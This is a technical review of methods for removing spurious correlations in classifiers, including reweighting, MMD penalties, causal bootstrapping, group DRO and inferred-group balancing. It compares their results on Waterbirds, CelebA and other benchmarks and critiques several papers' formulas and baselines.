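In *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, Makar, Packer and colleagues (2022) prove that joint balancing leads to the right classifier under the graph Y → X ← S, with a hidden common cause of Y and S. They consider all the distributions obtained by changing P(S | Y) while keeping P(Y) and P(X | Y, S) fixed. One of these is the unconfounded distribution P°, in which P°(S | Y) = P(S). The weights u turn averages over the training data into averages over P°.

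The weighting requires overlap (the positivity condition), meaning that every combination of label and attribute that occurs under P° must also occur in training. Waterbirds meets this condition, with 56 training images in its rarest combination. In one experiment in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026), the training set contains only landbirds on land and waterbirds on water. Two of the weights then have a denominator of zero, and no weighting of the images can make Y and S independent.

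Proposition 1 in Makar and colleagues' paper has two parts. The best possible predictor under P° uses only the core feature C, and it is also the best risk-invariant predictor. The proof is short:

1. Under P° nothing links Y and S, so Y can influence the image only through C. Once C is known, the rest of the image gives no further information about Y, and P°(Y | X) = P°(Y | C).
2. The paper assumes that C can be recovered exactly from the image, so a classifier that sees only the image can compute this prediction.
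3. The expected loss of a predictor based on C depends only on P(C | Y) and P(Y). Both are the same in every distribution considered, so the loss is too.
4. A better risk-invariant predictor would also have a lower loss under P°, where this one is already the best.

The second step is a strong assumption for photographs, because the background can affect how much of the core feature is visible, as when reeds hide half a duck.

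### Adding a penalty on the features

The proposition describes the best predictor given unlimited data, but a weighted network trained on a finite sample can still pick up accidental associations with the background. Makar and colleagues therefore apply covariate balance to the network's learned features φ(X) as well, adding a penalty that pushes φ(X) to have the same distribution for both values of S.

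They measure the imbalance by the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). For a large family of functions of the features, it is the biggest difference between a function's average at S = 0 and its average at S = 1. With the family they use, the MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical. Training then minimises

Σᵢ uᵢ ℓ(h(φ(xᵢ)), yᵢ) + α · MMD²

where h turns the features into a prediction and α sets the strength of the penalty. The MMD is computed from weighted images too.

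Without the weights, the penalty would penalise correct answers, because the two backgrounds in Waterbirds have different mixes of birds. Under P° both backgrounds have the same mix, so a classifier that uses only C has an MMD of zero. The penalty can then rule out classifiers that use the background while still allowing the best classifier.

For linear classifiers, Makar and colleagues also estimate how much the penalty helps. They split each image into a component along the direction in which the two backgrounds differ on average, with size at most B⊥, and a remainder with size at most B∥. Their upper bound on a term that governs overfitting is proportional to √(B∥² + B⊥²)/√n without the penalty and to B∥/√n with the MMD held at zero. If B⊥ is three times B∥, the penalised classifier achieves the same bound with a tenth of the images. These are worst-case bounds for data drawn from P°,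 so a real network may gain much less.

Their first experiment used a version of Waterbirds in which gulls made up 90% of the birds on water backgrounds and warblers made up 90% of those on land. They hand-picked 500 clear backgrounds because many of the "water" scenes in Places show little water. They trained ResNet-50 networks in 20 simulations and varied the association between bird and background at test time. Combining weighting with an MMD penalty did best, especially when the test association was far from the training one. Among the methods without an MMD penalty, weighting did best. With the full set of backgrounds, the combination still did best when Y and S were associated in training, but it lost its lead when they were independent.

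The second experiment predicted pneumonia from chest X-rays in the CheXpert dataset, with the patient's sex as S. Makar and colleagues removed healthy women from the training data until 90% of the women had pneumonia and 90% of the men did not. Healthy women were then 2.5% of the training set, which gives them a weight of 7. The table shows the mean AUROC over five simulations. AUROC is the probability that the classifier scores a random patient with pneumonia higher than a random patient without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

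| Training | Test without the association | Test with the association |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| Weights only | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| Penalty only | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Weights and penalty | 0.75 | 0.85 |

Ordinary training scored 0.15 less than weighting in the last column, where it should do well because sex is still a useful clue. Its standard error there was 0.063, against 0.010 for weighting, so some of its runs probably went badly and it makes a weak baseline. The other three rows are more informative, and they support using the weights and the penalty together. But the combined method's score fell by 0.10 when the association disappeared. A risk-invariant classifier's score would not have changed, so the network was still using the patient's sex to some extent.

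Another option is to apply the penalty separately within each class, the condition Veitch and colleagues derived for anti-causal tasks. It is valid without weights, but it scored only 0.71 and 0.73. Makar and colleagues suspect the batches were too small. If a tenth of the images are positive, a batch of 16 contains only one or two positives for comparing the two values of S.

### Resampling derived from backdoor adjustment

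The same weights also follow from backdoor adjustment, with the label as the treatment and the image as the outcome:

P(x | do(y)) = Σ_s P(x | y, s) P(s)

Little and Badawy's causal bootstrapping draws a new set of images from P(x | do(y)) for each class and then trains an ordinary classifier on them. *Pulling Up by the Causal Bootstraps* (Gowda, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) extended the method to more causal graphs and tested it on deep networks.

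When S is recorded, the method makes N P(y) draws for class y, where N is the size of the training set. Each draw picks a given image of that class with probability 1 / (N P(y | s)). The expected number of copies of an image is therefore

N P(y) × 1 / (N P(y | s)) = P(y) / P(y | s) = u(y, s)

So causal bootstrapping with a recorded S is joint balancing by resampling. The derivation justifies the weights under this graph, but it does not produce a new training set.

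The experimental results support this. Gowda and colleagues trained networks to detect a partly collapsed lung in X-rays from two hospitals, with the hospital matching the diagnosis 95% of the time. They tested the networks on data without this association, on data with it reversed, and on X-rays from a third source.

| AUROC | No association | Reversed | Third source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.581 | 0.091 | 0.643 |
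| Simple upsampling | 0.743 | 0.756 | 0.746 |
| Causal bootstrapping | 0.730 | 0.728 | 0.740 |

Simple upsampling, which repeats images until each class has a balanced mix of hospitals, did at least as well as the causal method.

The causal derivation is more useful when the confounder is not recorded but a mediator Z is. Suppose a disease Y changes an X-ray X only through a biomarker Z (Y → Z → X), and an unrecorded factor influences both Y and X. To build the sample for class c, the method gives image i the weight P(zᵢ | c) / (N P(zᵢ | yᵢ)). It can draw an image from another class and relabel it as c. In this setting, causal bootstrapping scored between 0.736 and 0.740 on all three tests, while upsampling by hospital was impossible. However, Gowda and colleagues simulated the biomarker, which was present in 95% of the sick patients and 5% of the healthy ones. Finding a real biomarker that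 carries the disease's whole effect on an X-ray would be much harder.

Another approach leaves the training set alone and adjusts the features. In *Causality-aware counterfactual confounding adjustment for feature representations learned by deep models*, Chaibub Neto (2020) regresses each feature of a trained network on the label and the confounder, then subtracts the part due to the confounder. He reports that this compared well with a balancing method that adds synthetic examples of rare groups to Colored MNIST. Unlike balancing, the subtraction also requires the confounder's value for every test image.

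### Simple balancing against more complex methods

Sagawa and colleagues introduced Waterbirds to test group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which minimises the loss of the worst group instead of the average loss. During training, group DRO raises the weights of groups with high losses. Balancing fixes its weights in advance from the group sizes, so it cannot adjust them if some groups remain harder to learn than others.

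Sagawa and colleagues compared sampling the groups equally with group DRO, tuning both with worst-group accuracy on a validation set. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 63.7% with ERM, 88.0% with equal sampling and 91.4% with group DRO. They also used CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, where the task is to recognise blond hair and only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. Worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 47.8%, 83.3% and 88.9%, respectively. Equal sampling alone thus achieved most of group DRO's improvement over ERM.

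In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021), Youbi Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues repeated the comparison with more tuning. They tried 50 random combinations of settings for each method and ran each combination five times.

| Worst-group accuracy (%) | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 85.5 ± 1.0 | 79.7 ± 3.7 |
| Resampling to equal groups | 87.6 ± 1.6 | 84.3 ± 1.8 |
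| Discarding to equal groups | 89.1 ± 1.1 | 85.6 ± 2.3 |
| Group DRO | 87.1 ± 3.4 | 86.9 ± 1.1 |

On these two datasets, the differences among the three methods that use recorded groups are not statistically significant. Discarding was about seven times faster per pass than group DRO, averaged over all four datasets. ERM reached 85.5% on Waterbirds, more than 20 points above Sagawa and colleagues' result. The wider search for settings probably explains most of this gap, and it leaves only two to four points for balancing to gain.

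That search depended on recorded groups, because Youbi Idrissi and colleagues chose the settings by worst-group accuracy on validation data. When they chose by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy over the four datasets fell by 15.6 points for ERM, 17.2 for resampling and 10.4 for discarding. They conclude that recording S matters more for choosing a model than for training it.

Discarding images may do well because a removed image has no influence however long training runs. Weights lose much of their effect in long training, since large networks can fit every training image whatever its weight. In the study, resampling reached its best result early and then declined, while discarding stayed more stable. Stopping early also makes resampling more like discarding, because some images are never drawn. The best resampled Waterbirds network trained for only three passes. If each pass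 draws 4,795 images, the network sees each waterbird on land about 64 times in those three passes but never sees about a third of the landbirds on land.

*Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) gives a theoretical reason why discarding data can help linear classifiers that maximise the margin, the distance between the boundary and the nearest examples. Only the most extreme examples determine such a boundary, and a larger group tends to have more extreme ones. Cutting the groups to equal size therefore lowers the worst-group error when extreme values are common.

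Balancing did worse on MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which words such as "never" are associated with contradiction. Group DRO reached 78.0%, compared with 69.6% for resampling and 68.9% for discarding. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues suggest that these words appear in too few sentences to dominate training, and that full balancing therefore gives up a lot of data to remove a minor shortcut.

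### Results from 2025 and 2026

Balancing remains important in newer methods. Deep feature reweighting trains a network in the ordinary way, freezes everything except the last layer, and refits that layer on held-out images with groups of equal size. Hill and colleagues still rank it first among methods that retrain only the last layer. They also studied why retraining helps even when the held-out images are not fully balanced. Retraining improved greatly on ERM when the held-out set had better group balance than the training set, but brought no improvement when the balance was the same. The benefit therefore seems to come mainly from better balance, and the experiments did not support their initial hypothesis that held-out images help by avoiding a distortion in the features of the training images.

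The best strength of balancing is less clear. *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement* (2026) varies an exponent that amplifies the sampling weights of rare groups, where 1 gives the ordinary weighting. The best values were about 1.8 on Waterbirds and 1.2 on CelebA, and larger ones made training unstable. Both values are above 1, whereas Holstege and colleagues advise stopping short of full balance. Both results can be right, since Holstege and colleagues' formula is for a linear regression, and weights may have to be stronger to affect a large network at all.

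Other methods give each image its own weight. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) reports average weights on Waterbirds of 0.31 for landbirds on land, 6.32 for landbirds on water, 10.19 for waterbirds on land and 1.87 for waterbirds on water. With these averages, waterbirds make up 34% of the weighted images on land and 63% of those on water, so the association between bird type and background is much weaker but still present. Weights also vary widely within a group. For waterbirds on land, the middle half of the weights runs from 0.91 to 16.07.

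All these datasets have attributes with a few clear values. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Patch-wise Tumor Classification on High-Resolution Multimodal Images* (Asaad, Shadaydeh and Denzler, 2025) deals with a continuous attribute, the amount of tissue in each patch of a large microscope image. The researchers labelled a patch positive if it contained at least one pixel of tumour. Positive patches tended to be full of tissue, while negative ones were mostly empty background, so a network could use the amount of tissue as a shortcut. To form groups, the researchers had to divide the patches into "small" and "large" tissue, and they tried thresholds of 10% and 3% of the patch.

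They then used GERNE, a method from *Gradient Extrapolation for Debiased Representation Learning* (2025). At each step it draws one batch with the original bias and one with less, and computes the gradients g_b and g_lb, the directions in which each batch would adjust the network. The update uses

g_lb + β (g_lb − g_b)

which goes beyond the less biased batch, in the direction away from the biased one. If a share a of a class has a given attribute value, the second batch has a share (1 − c)a + c/A, where A is the number of values. With the recommended starting point of c = 1/2 and β = 1, the extrapolated share is 2(a/2 + 1/(2A)) − a = 1/A. On average, this is the same update as from a batch with equal groups. Other settings stop short of balance or go past it.

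| Accuracy (%) | Worst group, 10% cut | Class average, 10% cut | Worst group, 3% cut | Class average, 3% cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, chosen by class average | 63.8 | 93.5 | 48.9 | 93.5 |
| ERM, chosen by worst group | 73.5 | 92.3 | 69.5 | 92.9 |
| GERNE, chosen by worst group | 80.9 | 90.9 | 76.4 | 88.6 |

GERNE added about seven points to worst-group accuracy at each cut. Choosing the ERM network by worst-group accuracy had already added 10 points at one cut and 21 at the other, which fits what Youbi Idrissi and colleagues found.

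In the first row, moving the cut from 10% to 3% lowers the measured worst-group accuracy by 15 points, even though neither ordinary training nor selection by class average uses the cut. Balancing two categories also leaves differences within them. A patch with 12% tissue and one with 95% both count as "large", and the fuller patches may still be more likely to contain tumour. The kidney stone figures have the same weakness, because they divide the stones only at 2 cm.

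Tissue size is also more closely tied to the label than a pasted background is. A patch with less than 3% tissue must contain less than 3% tumour, so some of these patches are hard to classify because they show little tumour, which weighting cannot change. Asaad and colleagues leave to future work methods that handle continuous attributes without discretizing them.

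## Balancing with a spurious attribute inferred from a biased model

Joint balancing needs a label for the spurious attribute S on every training image, and most collections of photographs have none. Researchers can instead train a second network to rely on the shortcut as heavily as possible, and use its output in place of the missing labels. If this network classifies birds by their backgrounds, a waterbird that it classifies as a landbird is probably on land, so researchers can give that image more weight without labelling its background.

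An ordinary network's mistakes are the easiest output to use, but the network may not make any on the training set. The ResNet50 that Sagawa and colleagues trained on Waterbirds classified all the rare training images correctly, so its training errors would not have identified any of them. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Let Samples Sing in Chorus* that networks also misclassify images that are mislabelled or hard. When they grouped CelebA images using an ordinary network's errors and retrained with those groups balanced, worst-group accuracy was 44.4%, compared with 47.2% for ERM.

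The shortcut also has to be strong enough to show. In a simple model from Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Samples Speak*, the label y is 1 or −1, and an image has the features (Ba, y, noise). Here a is the spurious attribute, also 1 or −1, which matches y with probability ρ, and B is its strength relative to the core feature. The average image of class 1 is ((2ρ − 1)B, 1, 0), and the average image of the other class is the negative of that. Working out the distances, a bias-conflicting image is closer to the wrong class average exactly when

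(2ρ − 1)B² > 1

B must exceed 1.05 if the attribute matches the label 95% of the time, and 1.41 if it matches 75% of the time. When the shortcut is weaker than this, every image is closest to the average of its own class, so distances to the class averages cannot separate the groups, even if the classifier partly relies on the shortcut.

### Inverse propensity weights from a biased classifier

In *Revisiting the Dataset Bias Problem from a Statistical Perspective* (2024), Do, Nguyen and colleagues take the core feature C as the treatment, the label Y as the outcome and S as the confounder. The propensity score is then P(C | S), for example the probability of a waterbird's body given a land background. C is not recorded either, but they assume that it takes a distinct value for each class, so they use P(Y | S) instead and weight each image by 1/P(y | s).

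These are almost the joint-balancing weights u(y, s) = P(y)/P(y | s), since

1/P(y | s) = u(y, s)/P(y)

The factor 1/P(y) is the same for every image of a class. Both sets of weights therefore give the same mix of backgrounds within each class and make Y and S independent. They differ only in the total weight of each class. Joint balancing keeps the original class proportions, while weighting by 1/P(y | s) gives every class the same total weight.

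Of the 3,554 Waterbirds training images with land backgrounds, 56 show waterbirds, so each of these gets a weight of 3,554/56 = 63.5. A landbird on land gets 1.02. The effective sample size falls to about 385, compared with 1,190 for joint balancing, because the weights on the rarest images now also compensate for the small size of their class. The difference hardly matters in most of Do and colleagues' own experiments, where the classes are about equal in size.

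The causal justification starts from backdoor adjustment. If p_θ(y | c, s) is the classifier's predicted probability, its prediction under an intervention on C is the average of p_θ(y | c, s) over P(s). The logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms (Jensen's inequality), so

−log Σ_s P(s) p_θ(y | c, s) ≤ −Σ_s P(s) log p_θ(y | c, s)

The left side is the loss of the interventional prediction, and the right side is an average of ordinary losses that can be estimated from weighted data. Averaging the right side over P(c) gives each combination of c and s the weight P(c)P(s). Since the combination occurs in the data with frequency P(c, s), the correct weight for an image is P(c)/P(c | s), which is the joint-balancing weight. Do and colleagues omit P(c) from this weight. Because P(c) is at most 1 and losses are never negative, their weighted loss is still an upper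 bound, but a looser one.

The two sides of the inequality are equal when the prediction does not depend on s once c is known, which is how the desired classifier behaves. A low weighted loss therefore guarantees a low interventional loss if the weights use the true propensities and unconfoundedness and positivity hold. The inequality does not help estimate the propensities.

For that, Do and colleagues train a biased classifier p_ψ(y | x) with the generalised cross-entropy loss

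(1 − p_ψ(y | x)^τ)/τ, with 0 < τ ≤ 1

The gradient of the generalized cross-entropy loss is the gradient of the usual loss, −log p_ψ(y | x), multiplied by p_ψ(y | x)^τ. With τ = 0.7, an image whose correct label has a predicted probability of 90% keeps 93% of its usual influence, while an image at 10% keeps only 20%. This shifts training toward images that are easy for the network. If the background is easier to learn than the bird, most of these are images where the background matches the label, and the network relies increasingly on the background. Do and colleagues took this loss from an earlier debiasing method, Learning from Failure (LfF).

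The weight of an image is then

w = min(1/p_ψ(y | x), γ)

where the cap γ stops the weight from growing without limit as the probability approaches zero. To keep training stable, the researchers rescale the weights so that the largest possible one is 10. With γ = 200, an image that the biased classifier is sure about has a weight of 0.05, and a network would learn very slowly from the great majority of its data. They therefore start all images at the same weight β and move each one in a straight line to its final value over T steps, so that its weight at step t is β + (t/T)(w − β).

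The experiments use versions of three datasets in which only 0.5% of the training images conflict with the bias. The shortcut is the background colour of the digits in Colored MNIST, the type of corruption applied to images of everyday objects in Corrupted CIFAR10, and gender in Biased CelebA.

| Test accuracy (%) | Colored MNIST | Corrupted CIFAR10 | Biased CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 80.2 | 28.0 | 77.4 |
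| Weights from the recorded attribute | 96.2 | 36.5 | 86.5 |
| Weights from the biased classifier | 95.6 | 45.8 | 87.5 |
| Output adjustment with the recorded attribute | 97.4 | 45.5 | 87.7 |

On Corrupted CIFAR10, the estimated weights did nine points better than weights computed from the recorded attribute. If the method worked only by recovering the propensity score, the recorded attribute should have done at least as well, so the estimated weights must have some other advantage. They may be less extreme, or they may also give more weight to images that are hard for other reasons.

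The experiments with the cap also favour weights short of full balance. On Colored MNIST with 0.5% conflicting images, accuracy on conflicting test images was highest at γ = 200. The inverse propensity weight, which would give full balance, is 1,800 if the conflicting digits are spread evenly over the nine other colours, because P(y | s) is then 0.005/9 for each such combination. Do and colleagues take the result as support for their theory because 0.995/0.005 is about 200, the weight at which the conflicting digits together count as much as the matching ones. At that weight, colour still gives the right label for half of the weighted digits, compared with a tenth under independence.

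If the biased classifier trains for too long, it also learns the shapes of the digits. It then assigns a high probability to the correct digit in conflicting images, which gives those images low weights. In tests with 2 to 80 passes through the data, shorter training generally improved accuracy on conflicting images, though fewer than about ten passes could leave the biased classifier too inaccurate. Do and colleagues acknowledge that the best cap and training time both depend on how common conflicting images are, which is unknown when nobody has recorded the attribute.

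The method in the last row of the table uses the same ratio without weighting images. It multiplies the network's output for each class by P(y | s) during training and omits this factor at test time. The factor already accounts for what the background predicts, so learning the background lowers the training loss less. When the attribute was recorded, this method did at least as well as weighting or resampling in all nine of Do and colleagues' comparisons. *Pseudo Bias-Balanced Learning for Debiased Chest X-ray Classification* (2022) uses this type of loss for medical images, and notes that the loss requires an estimate of the bias distribution because labelling every possible attribute would be impractical.

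Zhou and Zhu (2024), in *Fighting Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via a Causal Learning Perspective*, derive weights of 1/P(s | y) for text. They treat the real dataset as a sample from a complete one, in which every class contains each spurious feature equally often, with some combinations of class and feature more likely to be missing from the sample. Their weights equal u(y, s)/P(s), so weighting by them also removes the association, but it makes the values of S equally common instead of the classes. To estimate the propensity P(s | y), they treat the examples of each class that a first model classifies correctly as the majority group and those it misclassifies as the minority group.

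The test data were restaurant reviews rewritten in the style of Hemingway or Shakespeare, with style associated with the rating. Worst-group accuracy was 85.0% with ERM and 85.7% with the weights alone. The full method, which also separates the learned features and favours those that appear necessary and sufficient for the label, reached 88.7% with the weights and 87.0% without them. Replacing the propensity estimate with the weighting rules of two older methods gave 88.3% and 89.2%. Each figure comes from a single run, so these differences give little reason to prefer the derived weights to the older rules.

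### Matching the features of each class

Zhao and colleagues call their method class-conditional distribution balancing (CCDB). They avoid assigning a value of S to each image, and choose weights that make the label as hard as possible to predict from the spurious part of a network's features. The entropy H(Y) measures uncertainty about the label, H(Y | S) measures the uncertainty that remains when S is known, and the mutual information I(S; Y) is the difference. Minimising −H(Y | S) therefore means minimising

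−H(Y | S) = I(S; Y) − H(Y)

= Σ_y P(y) KL(P(S | y) ‖ P(S)) + Σ_y P(y) log P(y)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only when two distributions are the same. The first sum is smallest when every class has the same distribution of S, and the second is smallest when all classes are the same size. In the Waterbirds training set, H(Y) is 0.78 bits and H(Y | S) is 0.24 bits, so knowing the background removes more than two thirds of the uncertainty about the bird's class. With ideal weights, both would be one bit, the maximum for two classes.

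If S were recorded, the ideal weights would be proportional to 1/P(y | s). They would give all classes equal total weight and give each class the same distribution of backgrounds as the whole dataset. CCDB and Do and colleagues' method both approximate this weighted dataset, but in different ways.

CCDB works in three stages:

1. Train a biased network on a random part of the training data, half of it for Waterbirds and CelebA. A penalty pulls the features of images in the same class together.
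2. Compute this network's features for all training images, and learn weights that bring the distribution of features in each class close to the distribution in the whole dataset.
3. Train a new classifier, drawing images with probabilities proportional to their weights.

The KL divergence is hard to estimate for thousands of continuous features, so the second stage treats every distribution as Gaussian and uses the squared 2-Wasserstein distance, roughly the cost of moving one distribution onto the other. For class k it is

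‖μ_k − μ‖² + trace(Σ_k + Σ − 2(Σ^½ Σ_k Σ^½)^½)

where μ_k and Σ_k are the weighted mean and covariance of the class, and μ and Σ are those of the whole unweighted dataset. With a single feature, this reduces to (μ_k − μ)² + (σ_k − σ)², the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. Zhao and colleagues keep μ and Σ fixed because many different weightings could make the classes match each other if the target were free to move.

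The weights in each class are positive and sum to one, which gives every class the same total weight. They are the softmax of adjustable numbers that the researchers restrict to between −T and T, so no image can have more than e^(2T) times the weight of another in its class.

This limit affects the result on Waterbirds. To give both classes the same mix of backgrounds, a waterbird on land needs 54 times the weight of a waterbird on water. With T = 2 the largest possible ratio is 54.6, which is just enough. But Zhao and colleagues use T = 1.5, which they found worked best for this dataset, and this lowers the largest ratio to 20. At most 52% of the waterbirds' weight can then be on land, while balance requires 74%. They also report that images in the rare groups received roughly ten times the weight of those in the common groups. A ratio of exactly ten would put about 35% of the waterbirds'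 weight and 66% of the landbirds' weight on land, compared with 5% and 95% originally, so the association would be much weaker but still clearly present.

Zhao and colleagues claim that CCDB achieves covariate balance, with the label Y as a proxy for the core feature C. The method only brings the means and covariances of learned features closer together. This is the same kind of evidence of balance as a standardised mean difference, except that the covariates are learned features that may not correspond to the background.

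The second stage assumes that the features contain almost nothing except S. If they also describe the bird, matching the classes will give extra weight to waterbirds that look like landbirds. Some of these images will be unclear, and others may be mislabeled. If the features separate the two classes completely, no weights can match the classes, for the same reason that weighting cannot balance patients when positivity fails.

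The paper's experiments show this risk. Without the penalty in the first stage, the features mainly followed the class. Adding the penalty improved accuracy by up to 16 points, most on Waterbirds and Corrupted CIFAR10. Training the biased network on less data made the Colored MNIST features group more clearly by colour. On Waterbirds, the features at first followed the background more closely as the share of data fell, but less closely again at 10%, where only about 480 images remained.

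Even so, the method performed well, with worst-group accuracy of 90.5% on Waterbirds and 85.3% on CelebA, compared with 72.6% and 47.2% for ERM. Group DRO, using recorded group labels, did about one point better on Waterbirds and four points better on CelebA. The ERM figures are a weak baseline, since Youbi Idrissi and colleagues got much better results from ERM by using recorded group labels to choose its settings.

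CCDB chooses its final model without labels for the spurious attribute, using average or worst-class accuracy on validation images. However, the Waterbirds validation set was in effect balanced in advance, with half of each class shown on land and half on water, so even ordinary accuracy penalises a classifier that uses the background. CelebA's validation set is not balanced in this way, as only 6% of the blond people in it are men.

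### Weights from a confusion matrix

A single Gaussian fits poorly when the images of a class form several clusters, such as waterbirds on water and waterbirds on land. *Fine-Grained Class-Conditional Distribution Balancing for Debiased Learning* (Zhao and Zhang, 2026) therefore returns to discrete groups. Its method, FG-CCDB, first trains a biased network on a random 10% of the data. It then selects the half of each class's images on which this network is most confident, and trains a second biased network on those. Few of the selected images should be bias-conflicting, so the second network should depend even more on the shortcut. Zhao and Zhang usually repeat the selection and retraining three times.

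An image's inferred attribute is the class that the last biased network predicts for it. This attribute and the label together place the image in one cell of a confusion matrix. The researchers call each cell a mode, and M_ij is the number of images with inferred attribute i and label j. With ten classes there are a hundred modes, and the prediction matches the label in ten of them.

An inferred value of i covers everything that makes the network choose class i, whether a background, an object or an unnamed mixture. The first version of the paper, *Fine-Grained Bias Exploration and Mitigation for Group-Robust Classification* (Zhao, Zhang and Li, 2025), explicitly assumed that each class has one abstract bias attribute, which can combine several types of bias. With two classes, the inferred attribute has only two values, however many shortcuts the images contain.

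Let P_ij be the share of class j that has inferred attribute i, and q_i the share of all images that has it. To give every class the same distribution of the attribute, Zhao and Zhang use

W_ij = q_i / P_ij

In the earlier notation this is P(s)/P(s | y), the joint-balancing weight.

The paper, however, gives each image a weight of W_ij/M_ij instead of W_ij. It describes this as spreading the weight evenly over the M_ij images in a mode. The total weight of the mode is then W_ij, but for balance it should be proportional to M_ij W_ij. The following table compares both weightings on Waterbirds, with the true groups in place of the inferred modes.

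| Group | W_ij | W_ij/M_ij | Share of its class in the data | Share when each image has weight W_ij | Share when each image has weight W_ij/M_ij |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 0.78 | 0.00022 | 95% | 74% | 13% |
| Landbirds on water | 5.18 | 0.02815 | 5% | 26% | 87% |
| Waterbirds on land | 14.73 | 0.26306 | 5% | 74% | 98% |
| Waterbirds on water | 0.27 | 0.00026 | 95% | 26% | 2% |

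The printed image weights reverse the association between bird and background instead of removing it. After weighting, about 98% of the waterbirds are on land and 87% of the landbirds are on water. A rule that uses only the background is right for 95% of the original images, and the opposite rule is right for 95% of the total weight. The classes are also unbalanced, with waterbirds going from 23% of the images to 72% of the weight. On CelebA, the same calculation with the true groups raises the share of men among blond people from 6% to 92%. It would be 42% if sex and hair color were independent.

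This is calculated from the printed formulas, and the released code may compute the weights differently. But the paper states that the ratio of the largest weight to the smallest is 1,000, compared with 100 for ordinary group balancing. In the table, this ratio is 0.26306/0.00022, or about 1,180 using unrounded weights. Weights of q_i/M_ij would balance the backgrounds and make the two classes equal, but their ratio on Waterbirds would be 62. The stated ratio therefore fits the printed formula much better than it fits balancing.

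Zhao and Zhang say they deliberately chose the stronger weighting because common modes contain more varied images, and equal total weights may not offset them. That could be a good practical reason to go beyond balance, but going beyond balance is incompatible with their claim that the weights implicitly achieve covariate balance.

Overcorrection probably does less harm when there are more classes. In Colored MNIST with 0.5% conflicting digits, spread evenly over the other colours, the printed weights put less than 0.01% of each class's weight on digits in the usual colour and divide the rest equally among the other nine colours. Knowing the colour then rules out only one class in ten, which helps a classifier little, whereas with two classes it would identify the correct one. This may help explain why FG-CCDB's largest advantages over group DRO are on ten-class data.

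| Test accuracy (%) | Colored MNIST, 0.5% conflicting | Corrupted CIFAR10, 0.5% conflicting | Colored MNIST, 5% conflicting | Corrupted CIFAR10, 5% conflicting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 35.2 | 23.1 | 82.2 | 39.4 |
| Group DRO, recorded groups | 63.1 | 33.4 | 84.2 | 57.3 |
| CCDB | 83.2 | 55.1 | 96.4 | 74.6 |
| FG-CCDB | 89.0 | 55.3 | 98.2 | 78.1 |

On the two-class datasets, FG-CCDB reached a worst-group accuracy of 90.6% on Waterbirds, practically the same as CCDB, and 89.2% on CelebA, four points higher than CCDB. Zhao and Zhang also ran their weighting with the recorded attributes, as in the table of weights above, and reached a worst-group accuracy of 91.8% on Waterbirds and 89.1% on CelebA. If the code follows the printed formula, the networks did well despite a reversed association in their training data. Pretraining may have helped, and so may selecting models on the balanced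 Waterbirds validation set. However, the average accuracy given for this version on Waterbirds is 91.5%, lower than its worst-group accuracy. An average over the test images cannot be below the accuracy of the worst group, so one of the two numbers must be wrong or come from different data.

The inferred modes are useful although they only loosely match the true groups. For the smallest group, the F1 score, which combines the share of the group that the method finds with the share of its guesses that are right, was 0.64 on Waterbirds and 0.47 on CelebA. Replacing the recorded groups with inferred ones lowered the worst-group accuracy of group DRO from 91.4% to 88.5% on Waterbirds and from 88.9% to 85.2% on CelebA. Zhao and Zhang acknowledge that the biased network gives a weaker signal on CelebA. Blond people in that dataset are nearly all women, but the others are 52% women and 48% men,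 so dark hair barely predicts gender.

UrbanCars tests the method with two shortcuts at once, the background and an object beside the car. The table shows accuracy on data like the training set, and how many percentage points accuracy falls when the background, the object, or both are unusual for the class.

| UrbanCars | Accuracy (%) | Unusual background | Unusual object | Both unusual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
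| ERM | 97.6 | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| Group DRO, both shortcuts recorded | 91.6 | −10.9 | −3.6 | −16.4 |
| DDB | 86.4 | −1.9 | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| FG-CCDB | 93.0 | −4.2 | −7.4 | −4.9 |

DDB, which trains its biased network on synthetic images that follow the bias, has the smallest drops in accuracy but also the lowest starting accuracy. FG-CCDB starts at 93.0% and still classifies about 88% of images correctly when both shortcuts point to the wrong class, compared with about 28% for ERM. Its accuracy drops more when only the object is unusual than when both shortcuts mislead. This is expected when one inferred attribute covers both shortcuts, because the biased network easily misclassifies a car with two misleading cues, while a car with one misleading and one helpful cue may end up in the majority mode.

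### Annotation-free results from 2025 and 2026

Newer methods mostly leave the network's features in place and retrain its last layer. *Let Samples Speak* introduced NSF, which puts an image in the minority group if it is closer to another class's average than to its own class's average. In each class, NSF then takes the midpoint between the two groups' averages and learns to shrink the features that keep images away from that midpoint. In the simple model with features (Ba, y, noise), this removes the spurious feature and keeps the core one.

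The same group's newer method, CHORD, also uses features from other pretrained networks. It divides every class into typical images and outliers separately for each network. To test each division, it shrinks the features that separate the two subsets in the classifier being corrected. Outliers that then move back to their own class count as minority images, and those identified through several networks appear more often in the retraining. This test is meant to exclude images that are unusual for reasons unrelated to the shortcut.

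| Worst-group accuracy (%) | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 72.6 | 47.2 |
| CCDB | 90.5 | 85.3 |
| FG-CCDB | 90.6 | 89.2 |
| NSF | 91.1 | 84.3 |
| CHORD | 93.1 | 89.1 |
| Group DRO, recorded groups | 91.4 | 88.9 |
| Deep feature reweighting, recorded groups | 92.9 | 88.3 |

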